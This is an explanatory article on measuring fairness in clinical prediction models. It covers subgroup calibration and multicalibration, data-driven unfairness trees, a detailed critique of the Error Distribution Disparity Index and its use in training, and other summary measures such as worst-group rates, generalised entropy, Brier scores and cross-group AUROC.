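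Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool, and suggest drawing one for each subgroup when checking fairness. The plot shows where the model overestimates or underestimates risk and how much data supports each part of the curve. They advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which produces only a p-value. With too little data, the test can miss an error in a small group, and it can flag a trivial error in a very large one.

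### Calibration in many overlapping groups

A model can be calibrated for women and for Black patients but not for Black women. Multicalibration requires calibration in a large collection of groups that may overlap. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a tolerance α. In every bin of predicted risk within every group, the average outcome and the average prediction may differ by at most α. An algorithm looks for a group and bin that break this limit, adjusts the predictions for those patients, and repeats until it finds no more. It skips combinations of group and bin that contain too few patients, because correcting them would fit the model to chance.

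The largest clinical test used the records of Clalit, an Israeli health insurer. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, applied an algorithm of this kind to the Pooled Cohort Equations, with 1,021,041 patients, and to FRAX, which predicts osteoporotic fractures, with 1,116,324. They defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Their preliminary results, presented in 2019, give the spread of calibration-in-the-large across these subgroups as a ratio, where 1 means predicted and observed events match.

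| Model | All patients, before | Middle 60% of subgroups, before | Middle 60% of subgroups, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 |
| FRAX | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

Before recalibration, the overall ratios were almost perfect, but two in five subgroups were outside the ranges in the third column. In the published results, recalibration reduced the variance across subgroups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX, without making either model worse at ranking patients.

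These improvements are large, but the conditions were favourable. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the smallest subgroups had 5,000 patients, and the researchers tested the algorithm on the 30% of patients they had held back, who came from the same insurer as the rest.

Lett and colleagues studied smaller groups and got smaller gains. They predicted hospital admission for 160,016 emergency visits at one Boston hospital and 22,222 at a children's hospital. At the first, correcting each attribute separately lowered the average ECE across groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together from 0.083 to 0.074, and correcting their combinations lowered it to 0.065. At the children's hospital, it fell from 0.111 to 0.086 and 0.080, respectively. The errors on new patients were still well above the algorithm's tolerance of 0.01, though chance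 probably inflated the figures for the smallest groups. For American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made up about 0.1% of visits, the final ECE was 0.097, with a confidence interval from 0.033 to 0.159.

Ordinary calibration of the whole population, for example by isotonic regression (fitting a curve that never falls), is simpler and sometimes works as well. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmark tests in which it gave better multicalibration than setting aside data for a separate multicalibration step. *Measuring multi-calibration* also found isotonic regression hard to beat.

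Recalibration also doesn't explain why a group's risks were wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* warns against adjusting a model without asking about the cause. In Black veterans, for example, recalibrating PREVENT corrected only part of the underestimation of risk. Harris and colleagues suggest that the remaining error comes from how PREVENT handles other causes of death. The model allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else first, but it treats cancer, overdose, suicide and injury as one category, in the proportions found in the patients used to develop it. They argue that shifting or stretching the predictions can't correct the error where that mix is different. They have not yet tested this explanation by rebuilding the model with separate causes of death.

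### Finding groups that nobody listed in advance

Multicalibration still needs someone to choose the groups. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) propose searching for them with an "unfairness tree", which divides patients step by step into groups that vary in how observed risk differs from predicted risk.

At each step, the algorithm takes one patient characteristic at a time, such as age, and puts the patients in order. It then compares two running totals, the share of all observed events and the share of all predicted events among patients up to each value z. The test statistic is the largest difference between them:

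T = max over z of |share of observed events with Z ≤ z − share of predicted events with Z ≤ z|.

For the invented groups A and B, group A had 50% of the predicted events but 38% of the observed ones, so T is about 12 points. To estimate how often chance would produce a difference this large, the algorithm shuffles the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times. It then splits the patients on the characteristic with the smallest p-value, if the result is significant after correction for the number of characteristics tested. The process repeats within each half, up to five levels deep.

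Treatment complicates the comparison because, if doctors treat high-risk patients effectively, fewer of them die and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore replace each observed outcome with an estimate of what would have happened under a reference treatment. The estimate combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives treatment. It is reliable if at least one of these models is correct and the data include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. The condition on the data is more likely to hold in a randomised trial than in ordinary hospital records.

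In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real miscalibration, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected a problem in 94% of simulations when the worst-affected group's log-odds were wrong by 0.5, enough to turn a true risk of 10% into a prediction of about 15.5%. When the log-odds were wrong by 0.25, it detected a problem in only 36%. Even with the 0.5 error, it identified the exact combination of two characteristics responsible in only 29% of simulations. Finding no split in a small hospital's data is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated for everyone.

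Neher and Wolfson then tested six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in the early 1990s. The models had similar AUROCs, between 0.78 and 0.82, and were generally well calibrated. For one of the most detailed models, the tree isolated 5,013 patients whose risk the model underestimated. They were treated outside the United States, had no earlier cardiovascular disease, and had chest pain that took more than an hour to ease. The tree also isolated 5,993 US patients whose risk the model overestimated, defined by the location of the heart attack and the absence of severe heart failure. An audit by sex or age alone would not have checked either group separately.

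Most of the disparities reappeared in held-out patients, particularly in groups of at least 50. Their estimated sizes are still exploratory, because the researchers used the same data to find the groups and to measure the disparities. The groups also changed when the researchers used the tree to look for differences in true positive rate or positive predictive value instead of calibration.

The test compares shares of events, so it detects relative differences between groups but misses an error that affects every group proportionally. If a model underestimated every group's risk by the same 10%, the tree would not split. A hospital also needs to check the overall O:E ratio.

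## How does the Error Distribution Disparity Index work?

The Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI) compares each subgroup's error rate with the overall error rate, then averages the differences. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with FairEHR-CLP, a method for training models on hospital records. FairEHR-CLP creates an artificial counterpart for each patient, with similar health but a different demographic profile, and trains the model to represent the two similarly. The researchers used EDDI only to evaluate the trained models, alongside an averaged equalised-odds gap. The models predicted delirium, opioid use disorder and 30-day readmission in surgical patients aged 50 or over.

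For an attribute that divides patients into K subgroups, the formula is

EDDI = (1/K) Σ (ERₛ − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER),

where ERₛ is the error rate in subgroup s and OER is the overall error rate. Suppose a model makes 120 errors in 1,000 patients, so that OER is 12% and the divisor is 0.88.

| Group | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Deviation from 12% | Deviation ÷ 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
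| A | 600 | 60 | 10% | −2 points | −0.023 |
| B | 300 | 36 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 24 | 24% | +12 points | +0.136 |

The average of the last column is 0.038, which papers usually report as 3.8%. Each group counts equally in this average, however many patients it has. The divisor is the largest deviation any group could have. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so a group's rate can be at most OER below the overall rate or 1 − OER above it. Each group's value therefore lies between −1 and 1.

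Wang and colleagues proposed EDDI, arguing that equalised odds oversimplifies when subgroups differ widely in size and that clinical data need a measure suited to imbalanced outcomes, where far more patients lack the outcome than have it. In one of their datasets, 272 of 4,302 patients had delirium. Whether EDDI solves either problem depends on its formula.

### Why the signed average can be zero

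The 2024 version of EDDI adds positive and negative deviations together, so they can cancel. If every patient belongs to exactly one group, it is possible to say exactly when this happens. Let wₛ be group s's share of all patients. The overall error rate is the average of the group rates weighted by these shares, OER = Σ wₛERₛ. The average deviation is therefore the unweighted mean of the group error rates minus their weighted mean. Since the shares add up to 1, their average is 1/K, and the covariance between share and error rate across the groups is

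Cov(w, ER) = (1/K) Σ wₛERₛ − (1/K) × (1/K) Σ ERₛ.

Multiplying this by −K gives the average deviation, so

EDDI = −K × Cov(w, ER) / max(OER, 1 − OER).

The signed EDDI thus measures whether small groups have higher error rates than large ones. This can be useful, but it doesn't show whether error rates differ. If all the groups are the same size, their shares don't vary, so the covariance and the index are both zero whatever the error rates are.

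If a model is wrong for 5% of group A and 25% of group B, and the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is 15% and the deviations are −10 and +10 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85 gives −0.118 and +0.118, which average to zero. The result changes with the mix of patients even if each group's error rate stays the same.

| Share of patients in group A (5% errors) | Share in group B (25% errors) | Overall error rate | Signed EDDI |
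|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7% | +0.086 |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 23% | −0.104 |

Wang and colleagues treat lower values as fairer. By that standard, the model in the last row would be fairer than a model with equal error rates, because most of its patients belong to the group with more errors.

The deviations can also nearly cancel in real data. In the Boston sepsis study, the overall error rate is about 13%, and the three age groups deviate from it by roughly −12, −3 and +19 percentage points. The signed EDDI is only 0.014, although the oldest group's error rate is about 25 times the youngest group's.

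It isn't clear that Wang and colleagues followed their own formula, because their published scores are hard to reconcile with it. All of them are positive, and for sex in one dataset the score is 3.3%. With two groups, the formula reduces to

EDDI = (w₁ − ½)(ER₂ − ER₁) / max(OER, 1 − OER).

If 60% of the patients were men, a score of 3.3% under the printed formula would mean that the error rates of men and women differed by at least 16 points. That is unlikely unless the outcome was much more common in one sex, because the averaged equalised-odds gap for sex in the same data was only 2.8 points. If the formula averaged absolute deviations instead, the difference would be at most 6.6 points, so the scores look more like averages of absolute values. The guide to the public code of Wang and colleagues refers users to a separate notebook for the EDDI calculation and doesn't mention absolute values,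 so someone who follows the printed formula may not reproduce the published numbers.

### The divisor is usually just accuracy

If a model is right more often than wrong, the larger of OER and 1 − OER is 1 − OER, the overall accuracy. Dividing by accuracy makes little difference when accuracy is high; at an overall error rate of 5%, for example, it raises a deviation of 0.04 to 0.042. The divisor is never less than one half, so it can at most double a deviation.

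EDDI is therefore close to an average difference in percentage points, rather than a ratio of error rates. Suppose one model has an overall error rate of 2% and an error rate of 6% in some group, and another model has rates of 20% and 24%. The group's error rate is three times the overall rate under the first model and 1.2 times under the second, but the difference is 4 points in both cases. The group's EDDI values are 0.041 and 0.050. Dividing the difference by the overall error rate instead would give 2.0 and 0.2.

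Neither scale suits every purpose. A difference in percentage points gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 patients, which is often what a hospital wants to know. When the outcome is rare, though, nearly all error rates are small, and so are the differences between them.

### Unequal groups and rare outcomes

EDDI counts each group equally in its final average, which keeps a large group from hiding a small one. The averaged equalised-odds gap that Wang and colleagues used beside it also does this, because it counts every pair of groups equally and a group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) don't depend on its size. Unlike that gap, EDDI compares each group with the overall error rate, which is mostly the error rate of the largest groups. This comparison makes EDDI more sensitive to group sizes, as the table of 5% and 25% errors showed.

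EDDI has one advantage in small groups, because an error rate uses every patient in the group. Roy and colleagues point out that the evidence for a TPR gap is limited by the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group. A later study of EDDI used 33,721 intensive care patients, of whom 458 paid for their own care. A test set of one fifth of the patients would include about 92 of these 458. If a tenth of them died, as in the whole cohort, the TPR for death would be calculated from about nine people. With a true TPR of 60%, its standard error would be about 16 points, while an error rate of 10% on all 92 would have a standard error of about 3 points.

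The error rate is less noisy than the TPR, but it is also less informative about a TPR gap. If two groups have the same prevalence and FPR, a TPR gap of g changes the error rate by only prevalence × g. At 10% prevalence, a 30-point TPR gap produces a 3-point difference in error rate. That difference is about the size of its standard error, whereas the TPR gap is nearly twice its standard error of 16 points. Including patients without the outcome reduces the noise, but it shrinks the difference by a larger factor.

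For the same reason, EDDI doesn't solve the problem of rare outcomes. Suppose 2% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and the model wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients in both. It catches 80% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second. The error rates are

- first group: 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.3%
- second group: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

The model misses four times the proportion of sick people in the second group as in the first, but the groups' overall error rates differ by 1.2 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is 60 percentage points, while the signed EDDI is 0.005 if the second group makes up a tenth of patients.

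In the extreme case, a model flags nobody, so all its errors are missed cases and its error rate in each group equals the group's prevalence. Its EDDI is zero if the outcome is equally common in every group, and otherwise measures only the differences in prevalence. In the Boston data, such a model would have a signed EDDI of 0.002, which would make it look fairer than the sepsis model that hospitals use, whose signed EDDI is 0.014.

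### The sign-agnostic version

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, objected to adding positive and negative deviations together and proposed a version that squares them first. They start from the same value for each subgroup,

EDDIₛ = (ERₛ − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER),

and combine the values for an attribute as

EDDI = (1/K) √(Σ EDDIₛ²).

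They then average the results over attributes such as age, ethnicity and insurance. Squaring stops positive and negative terms from cancelling, so the index is zero only if all the groups have the same error rate. In the example with 5% and 25% errors in equal-sized groups, the two values are −0.118 and +0.118, their squares sum to 0.0277, the square root is 0.166, and half of that is 0.083. For the Boston sepsis model, the sign-agnostic index is about 0.087 and the signed index is 0.014.

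The abstract of the conference version by Hooman and colleagues calls this method "RMS-based (root mean square)", but the preprint's formula isn't a root mean square. A root mean square divides the sum of squares by K before taking the root, which gives √(0.0277/2) = 0.118 in the example. The preprint divides by K after taking the root, so its result is smaller by a factor of √K, or 1.4 for two groups and 2.2 for five. Anyone comparing EDDI scores from two papers needs to know which formula each paper used.

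The index depends on the number of groups, K, because it divides by K outside the square root. If every group's value is d or −d, the sum of squares is Kd², and the index is d/√K. A deviation of 0.118 in every group gives 0.083 with two groups, 0.053 with five and 0.037 with ten. If an analyst splits each of the two groups in half at random, leaving four groups with error rates of 5%, 5%, 25% and 25%, the index falls from 0.083 to 0.059. Attributes with many categories, such as race, will therefore tend to look fairer than attributes with two, such as sex. A root mean square, which divides by K inside the square root, is 0.118 in all of these cases.

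The effect is stronger when the model performs badly for only one group. If one group has a value of d and the rest are near zero, the index is about d/K. Asian patients made up 2% of the FAME study. Suppose a model there had a 40% error rate for Asian patients, four times its overall rate of 10%, and equal rates in the other four ethnic groups. The index for ethnicity would be 0.067. If there were no differences by age or insurance, the average over the three attributes would be 0.022, which would appear in the paper as an EDDI of 2.2%.

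Another way to deal with the signs is to add up absolute deviations. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a paper on synthetic text for fields such as healthcare, does this separately for each type of rate. Its "equality difference" for false positives is

Σ |FPR_overall − FPRₛ|,

and it defines the same sum for true positives, true negatives and false negatives. This keeps missed cases apart from false alarms, which EDDI does not. Because it is a sum and not an average, it has the opposite fault to Hooman and colleagues' formula, and grows as an analyst divides patients into more groups.

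Reversing every prediction of a model doesn't change its sign-agnostic EDDI. Each error rate e becomes 1 − e, so every deviation changes sign but keeps its size, and squaring removes the sign. The divisor, the larger of OER and 1 − OER, also stays the same. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has the same index as its exact opposite. A low EDDI, like a small equalised-odds gap, doesn't mean that a model is accurate. In the Boston data, a model that flagged nobody would have a sign-agnostic index of 0.016, less than a fifth of the real model's 0.087.

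### Using the index to train a model

Hooman and colleagues also built EDDI into the training of their model, FAME. The model predicts death, a long stay and mechanical ventilation from the first 24 hours of data in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Its inputs are demographic details, structured clinical data such as laboratory results, and doctors' and nurses' notes. FAME turns each of these three types of data into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and combines the embeddings to make a prediction. EDDI serves as a weight on each type of data and as a penalty in the function that training minimises.

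The weights start out equal, at one third each. After each round of training, the weight for data type m changes by

wₘ(new) = wₘ(old) + γ × (largest EDDI among the types − EDDIₘ),

and the model then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The data type with the highest EDDI gains nothing, and the others gain in proportion to how far below it they are. Suppose the EDDIs are 0.08 for demographic details, 0.04 for structured data and 0.02 for notes, and γ is 0.5. The weights go from 0.333 each to 0.333, 0.353 and 0.363, and after rescaling to 0.317, 0.337 and 0.346. Over many rounds, the model relies less on the type of data with the most uneven errors. (The preprint gives γ as 0.5 in its main text and 1.0 in its appendix, where it also limits the change to 0.05 per round.)

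To compute a separate EDDI for each data type, the researchers needed a separate prediction from each, so they attached a small prediction layer to each embedding and ran it on the training data after every round. They left these layers out of the training objective, so each layer kept its initial settings. This is a weakness in the method, because the labels from an untrained layer may have little to do with death. If a layer labelled every patient the same way, its EDDI would reflect only differences in prevalence between groups. Two such layers would have the same sign-agnostic EDDI even if one labelled every patient a death and the other labelled none.

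Hooman and colleagues report that the weight on demographic data fell steadily during training, and they connect this with the low EDDI of a model that used no demographic data. A simpler explanation is that the layers were untrained. A fixed layer that sees only demographic data will assign labels by age, ethnicity and insurance, so its error rates are likely to differ between those groups whether or not a trained model would use the data unfairly. In the researchers' comparison, the version that used EDDI weights without the feature-selection step had a higher EDDI than equal weighting on two of the three tasks.

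The penalty enters the training objective as

total loss = prediction loss + λ × EDDI,

where the prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to what actually happened. The EDDI term is the sign-agnostic index averaged over the three attributes, and λ sets how much it counts. The researchers tried values from 0.2 to 1.0 and chose 0.8.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's settings would change the loss, then moves the settings in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with a count of errors, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a patient who will die has a predicted risk of 40%. If a small change to the model raises the risk to 41%, the prediction is still an error and the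 count is the same. The slope of the error rate is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the count jumps and the slope is undefined. A penalty built from such counts has a gradient of zero, so the model learns from the prediction loss alone, whatever the value of λ.

The usual solution is to replace the count with something smooth. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) does this for the equalised-odds gap by replacing the share of patients whom the model flags in each group with their average predicted score, calculated separately for patients with and without the disease. An equivalent for EDDI would be a "soft" error of 1 − p for a patient with the outcome and p for a patient without it, where p is the predicted risk. The patient above would have a soft error of 0.60 at a risk of 40% and 0.59 at 41%, which would give the program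 a direction to move in.

Hooman and colleagues define the error rate as the percentage of predicted labels that don't match the truth. Their preprint doesn't describe a smooth substitute, though they may have used one. If they didn't, λ could still have affected the results indirectly, for instance if they chose the final version of the model using a validation loss that included the EDDI term. Their tests of λ don't settle whether the penalty had a direct effect. The EDDI was lowest at λ = 0.2, the smallest penalty they tried, and highest at λ = 1.0. They attribute this to the model learning poorly when the penalty was large, but the same pattern could arise if the penalty had no direct effect and the differences between runs were mostly chance.

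Small groups would cause problems even with a smooth version. The researchers trained on batches of 16 patients. If the program calculated the penalty within each batch, about 72% of batches would contain no Asian patients and about 80% would contain no patients who paid for their own care. A batch would have no error rate for a missing group, and when one of these groups did appear, its error rate would usually be based on a single patient.

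Lowering EDDI also does not necessarily help the patients whom the model serves worst. The index falls just as much when errors become more common in the better-off group as when they become rarer in the worse-off group. The prediction loss discourages these added errors but doesn't rule them out. In an earlier large-scale study, Pfohl (2020) found that penalizing differences between groups made clinical models perform worse and introduced calibration errors that varied by group.

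### Why anyone would still report it

EDDI's main attraction is that it condenses many comparisons. The FAME study had five ethnic groups, five insurance types and four age bands, which makes 26 pairs of groups and 52 differences if an analyst compares both TPR and FPR. EDDI gives one number for each attribute, and the values for individual groups show which have more errors than average. A reader can also calculate EDDI when a paper reports only the accuracy and size of each group, as is often the case.

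Comparing error rates is reasonable if the two kinds of mistake matter about equally. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) compares them for software that reviews requests for an insurer to approve care in advance. The evaluation counts both wrongly approving a request and needlessly passing it to a human reviewer as errors. Its main measure is the difference in error rate between two groups, p₁ − p₀, which the paper defends as a test of whether the software works consistently, rather than whether it approves the same share of requests in each group. With only two groups, this difference is easier to read than EDDI because it gives the size of the gap in percentage points and shows which group is worse off.

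EDDI doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, although in most clinical predictions they don't matter equally. Suppose a fifth of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. In group A, the model misses 10% of the patients with the disease and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. In group B, it misses 50% and wrongly flags 10%. The error rate is 18% in both groups, so the signed and sign-agnostic indices are both zero, even though the equal-opportunity gap is 40 points.

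EDDI therefore needs to be used with other measures. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman and Hashem (2026) compared several methods for making predictions of death in intensive care fairer, and their assessment of each method could change substantially depending on whether they looked at accuracy, sensitivity or false positive rate. They also found that results for a single attribute, such as ethnicity, could hide different patterns of error in subgroups defined by ethnicity, sex and insurance together, including some of the larger subgroups. An EDDI calculated one attribute at a time can miss these differences too.

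*Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics* describes a review of 42 publications that identified 63 fairness metrics, many of which depend on a decision threshold. EDDI also depends on one, so a score means little unless the paper reports the threshold.

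## What other measures summarise error across many groups?

Comparing k groups in pairs takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five groups need ten and ten groups need 45. EDDI reduces these comparisons to a single number. Other measures compare only the best-served and worst-served groups, calculate how widely all the groups are spread, or compare predicted risks without a decision threshold. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses the term "meta-metrics" for summaries that combine the groups' performance figures into one measure of disparity. In its simulations, every meta-metric overstated the true disparity, because chance variation adds to the differences between groups.

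Suppose two models are each tested on five groups with the same number of sick patients. These are their true positive rates (TPRs).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Model Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

### The largest difference, the ratio and the worst group

The largest difference is the highest group TPR minus the lowest. It is how many more of every 100 cases the model finds in the best-served group than in the worst-served one. The three groups in between don't affect it, so it is 30 points for both models here, although X does badly for one group and Y for four.

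The groups with the best and worst results may also have the least reliable figures. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an AUROC that fell with age from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.868 in those aged 85 and over. Of 21 comparisons between pairs of subgroups, only the one between patients aged 40 to 54 and those aged 85 and over had intervals that did not overlap. The evidence was therefore clearer for this difference than for the larger one between the youngest and oldest patients.

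The error rate ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, so 1 means equality. Model X misses 50% of cases in its worst-served group and 20% in the others, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Ratios show disparities in rare errors that look small in percentage points, but they depend on whether the analyst counts mistakes or successes. Error rates of 3% and 1% have a ratio of 3, while the matching accuracies of 97% and 99% have a ratio of 0.98. The ratio is unstable when the lowest error rate is close to zero and undefined when it is zero.

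Worst-group performance is the rate in the group the model serves worst, for example the largest FNR in any group. Unlike a difference or a ratio, it doesn't improve when the model gets worse for the other groups. If model X caught 50% of cases in every group, its largest difference would fall from 30 points to zero, but its worst-group TPR would still be 50%. The drawback is that it ignores performance in the other groups, so models X and Y have the same worst-group TPR even though X finds far more of the sick patients.

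*CardioMeta* (2026), which describes a model for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, recommends reporting worst-group results alongside averages. Of the seven subgroups it lists by sex, age and income, patients aged 65 and over had the worst result on every measure. The model missed 32.6% of cardiovascular disease in this group, compared with 26.8% in patients aged 18 to 44, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.031 compared with 0.020. However, the worst-served group can depend on the type of error, as it did for age in the Boston sepsis data.

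### How widely the groups are spread

The standard deviation uses every group. For K groups it is

SD = √(Σ (TPR_g − mean TPR)² / K),

or roughly how far a typical group lies from the average group. Model X has an average TPR of 74%, with four groups 6 points above it and one 24 points below, which gives an SD of 12 points. Model Y has an average of 56% and the same SD, because squaring treats one group falling behind in the same way as one group pulling ahead. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which would give 13.4 points for both.

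The coefficient of variation divides the SD by the mean to express spread relative to the model's average performance. For TPR it is 0.16 for model X and 0.21 for model Y, so Y looks less even across groups. For the share of cases missed, the SD is still 12 points for both models, but the means are 26% and 44%, so the coefficients are 0.46 and 0.27 and X looks less even. The predictions are the same in both calculations, so a coefficient of variation means little unless the rate used is reported.

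### Inequality between groups and within them

Economists have long measured how unevenly income is spread across a population. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply the same indices to predictions. They give each person a benefit b, calculated as the predicted label minus the true label plus 1. A correct prediction is worth 1, a false positive 2 and a false negative 0. This scale suits decisions in which being selected is desirable, such as a loan or a place on a care programme. They then calculate the generalised entropy index, which in the version they used for their experiments is

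E = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

where n is the number of people and μ is their average benefit. The index is half the squared coefficient of variation, calculated across individuals instead of groups, and it is zero when everyone has the same benefit.

Their example has ten people in three groups.

| Group | Benefit of each member | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 |
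| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The average benefit is 1 and the squared benefits add up to 14, so E = (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2. The between-group part is the same index calculated with each person's benefit replaced by their group's average. The squares then add up to 10.5, so this part is (10.5 − 10)/20 = 0.025. The remaining 0.175 is inequality within groups. Only an eighth of the total comes from differences between groups, so making the three averages equal would leave most of the inequality in place.

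This split is the index's main advantage, because a model can make groups look equal on average while treating the people inside them more unevenly. Speicher and colleagues prove that training a model to minimise only the between-group part can raise the total index. They also show that dividing people into finer groups, for example by race and sex together instead of race alone, never lowers the between-group part. The sign-agnostic EDDI, by contrast, falls when an analyst splits groups at random.

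The size of the between-group share is harder to interpret. Speicher and colleagues also allow a simpler benefit, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The total index is then (1 − p)/(2p), where p is the overall accuracy. For the Boston sepsis model, with an accuracy of about 87%, the total is about 0.076, and the part between the three age groups is about 0.009, or 11%. That looks modest for a model whose error rates differ so widely by age. The index also counts differences between correctly and wrongly predicted patients in the same group as inequality, and this within-group part usually makes up most of the total.

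The between-group index also depends on group size. Speicher and colleagues consider two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the people who should get a negative result. If the FPR is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, the index is 0.06, but if the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the index divides by the square of the average benefit, which is lower when the larger group does worse. A hospital concerned about a minority might well want the index to be higher when the smaller group does worse.

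In medicine, the benefit assigned to each prediction outcome should also be chosen carefully. A false positive counts as an extra benefit on the original scale, which is reasonable for a place on a care programme but not for an alert that leads to needless antibiotics.

### Measures that need no threshold

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review of fairness metrics described above, found 47 metrics that compare a model's performance across groups. Of these, 26 need a threshold and 21 use the predicted probabilities directly. Eleven of the 21 measure discrimination, five measure calibration and five measure overall performance, mostly with the Brier score or a similar measure.

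The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better, and two groups are compared by the difference between their scores. However, the score depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose 20% of group A have a disease, and the model correctly assigns a risk of 10% to four-fifths of the group and 60% to the rest. The Brier score is 0.12. In group B, 2% have the disease and the model gives everyone a risk of 2%, which doesn't help a doctor tell patients apart. Yet the Brier score is 0.02, about a sixth of group A's.

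Rescaling removes most of this effect. The scaled Brier score is 1 − Brier/(π(1 − π)), where π is the group's prevalence, so a model that predicts the group's prevalence for everyone scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Group A then scores 0.25 and group B 0. The measures Van Calster and colleagues consider essential to report are AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They do not include the Brier score.

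Equity-scaled AUROC, another measure in the review by Matos and colleagues, reduces the overall AUROC according to how far the groups differ from it:

equity-scaled AUROC = AUROC / (1 + Σ |AUROC − AUROC_g|).

The equity-scaled AUROC divides the overall AUROC by one plus the sum of the absolute differences between each group's AUROC and the overall figure. If every group matches the overall figure, the score equals the AUROC. Because the differences are summed, the penalty tends to grow with the number of groups, and a model that is worse for everyone can score higher. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.88 overall, 0.90 in three groups and 0.80 in two. The differences add up to 0.22, so its equity-scaled score is 0.88/1.22, or 0.72. A model with an AUROC of 0.78 overall and in every group scores 0.78, though it ranks patients less accurately in all five groups.

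### When a model ranks a whole group too low

Comparing AUROC between groups has a more basic limitation, because each group's AUROC uses only pairs of patients from that group. Suppose a model gives these scores to eight patients, and every score in group B is 40 points too low.

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of well patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90, 70 | 60, 45 |
| Group B | 50, 30 | 20, 5 |

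In each group, both sick patients score higher than both well patients, so both AUROCs are 1.0. Subtracting 40 from every score in group B did not change the order of its patients. But a care programme that fills four places by highest score will enrol a well patient from group A and leave out a sick patient from group B. Roy and colleagues calculate the AUROC gap in their audit from within-group values, so it would be zero here. They also check calibration in each group, which would reveal the error. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray models showed the same pattern, with similar AUROCs across race groups but unequal false alarms at a shared threshold.

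Comparing patients across groups exposes the problem. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, build on the cross-group AUROC (xAUC), which Kallus and Zhou proposed in 2019. It is the probability that a sick patient from group a has a higher score than a well patient from group b:

xAUC(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0, Gᵢ = a, Gⱼ = b),

where R is the score, Y the outcome and G the group. In the example, sick patients from A outscore well patients from B in all four pairs, so xAUC(A, B) is 1.0. Sick patients from B outscore well patients from A in only one pair of four, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.25.

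Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues extend this to the concordance index, which researchers use when patients are followed for different lengths of time. The index is the probability that, of two patients, the one who has the event first had the higher predicted risk. Their version, xCI(a, b), requires the patient who has the event first to come from group a and the other from group b.

Researchers tested models that predict death in 7,874 people aged 50 or over from one Minnesota county. For a standard Cox regression model, the concordance was 0.60 among men and 0.67 among women. When a man died before a woman, the model had given him the higher risk 80% of the time. When a woman died before a man, it had given her the higher risk only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. After the researchers removed sex from the model, these two cross-group figures were almost equal, at 64% and 63%,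 while the concordance within each sex barely changed. They then altered two blood measurements for all the women so that they partly revealed sex. The gap returned, at 77% and 46%, even though the model still did not use sex as an input.

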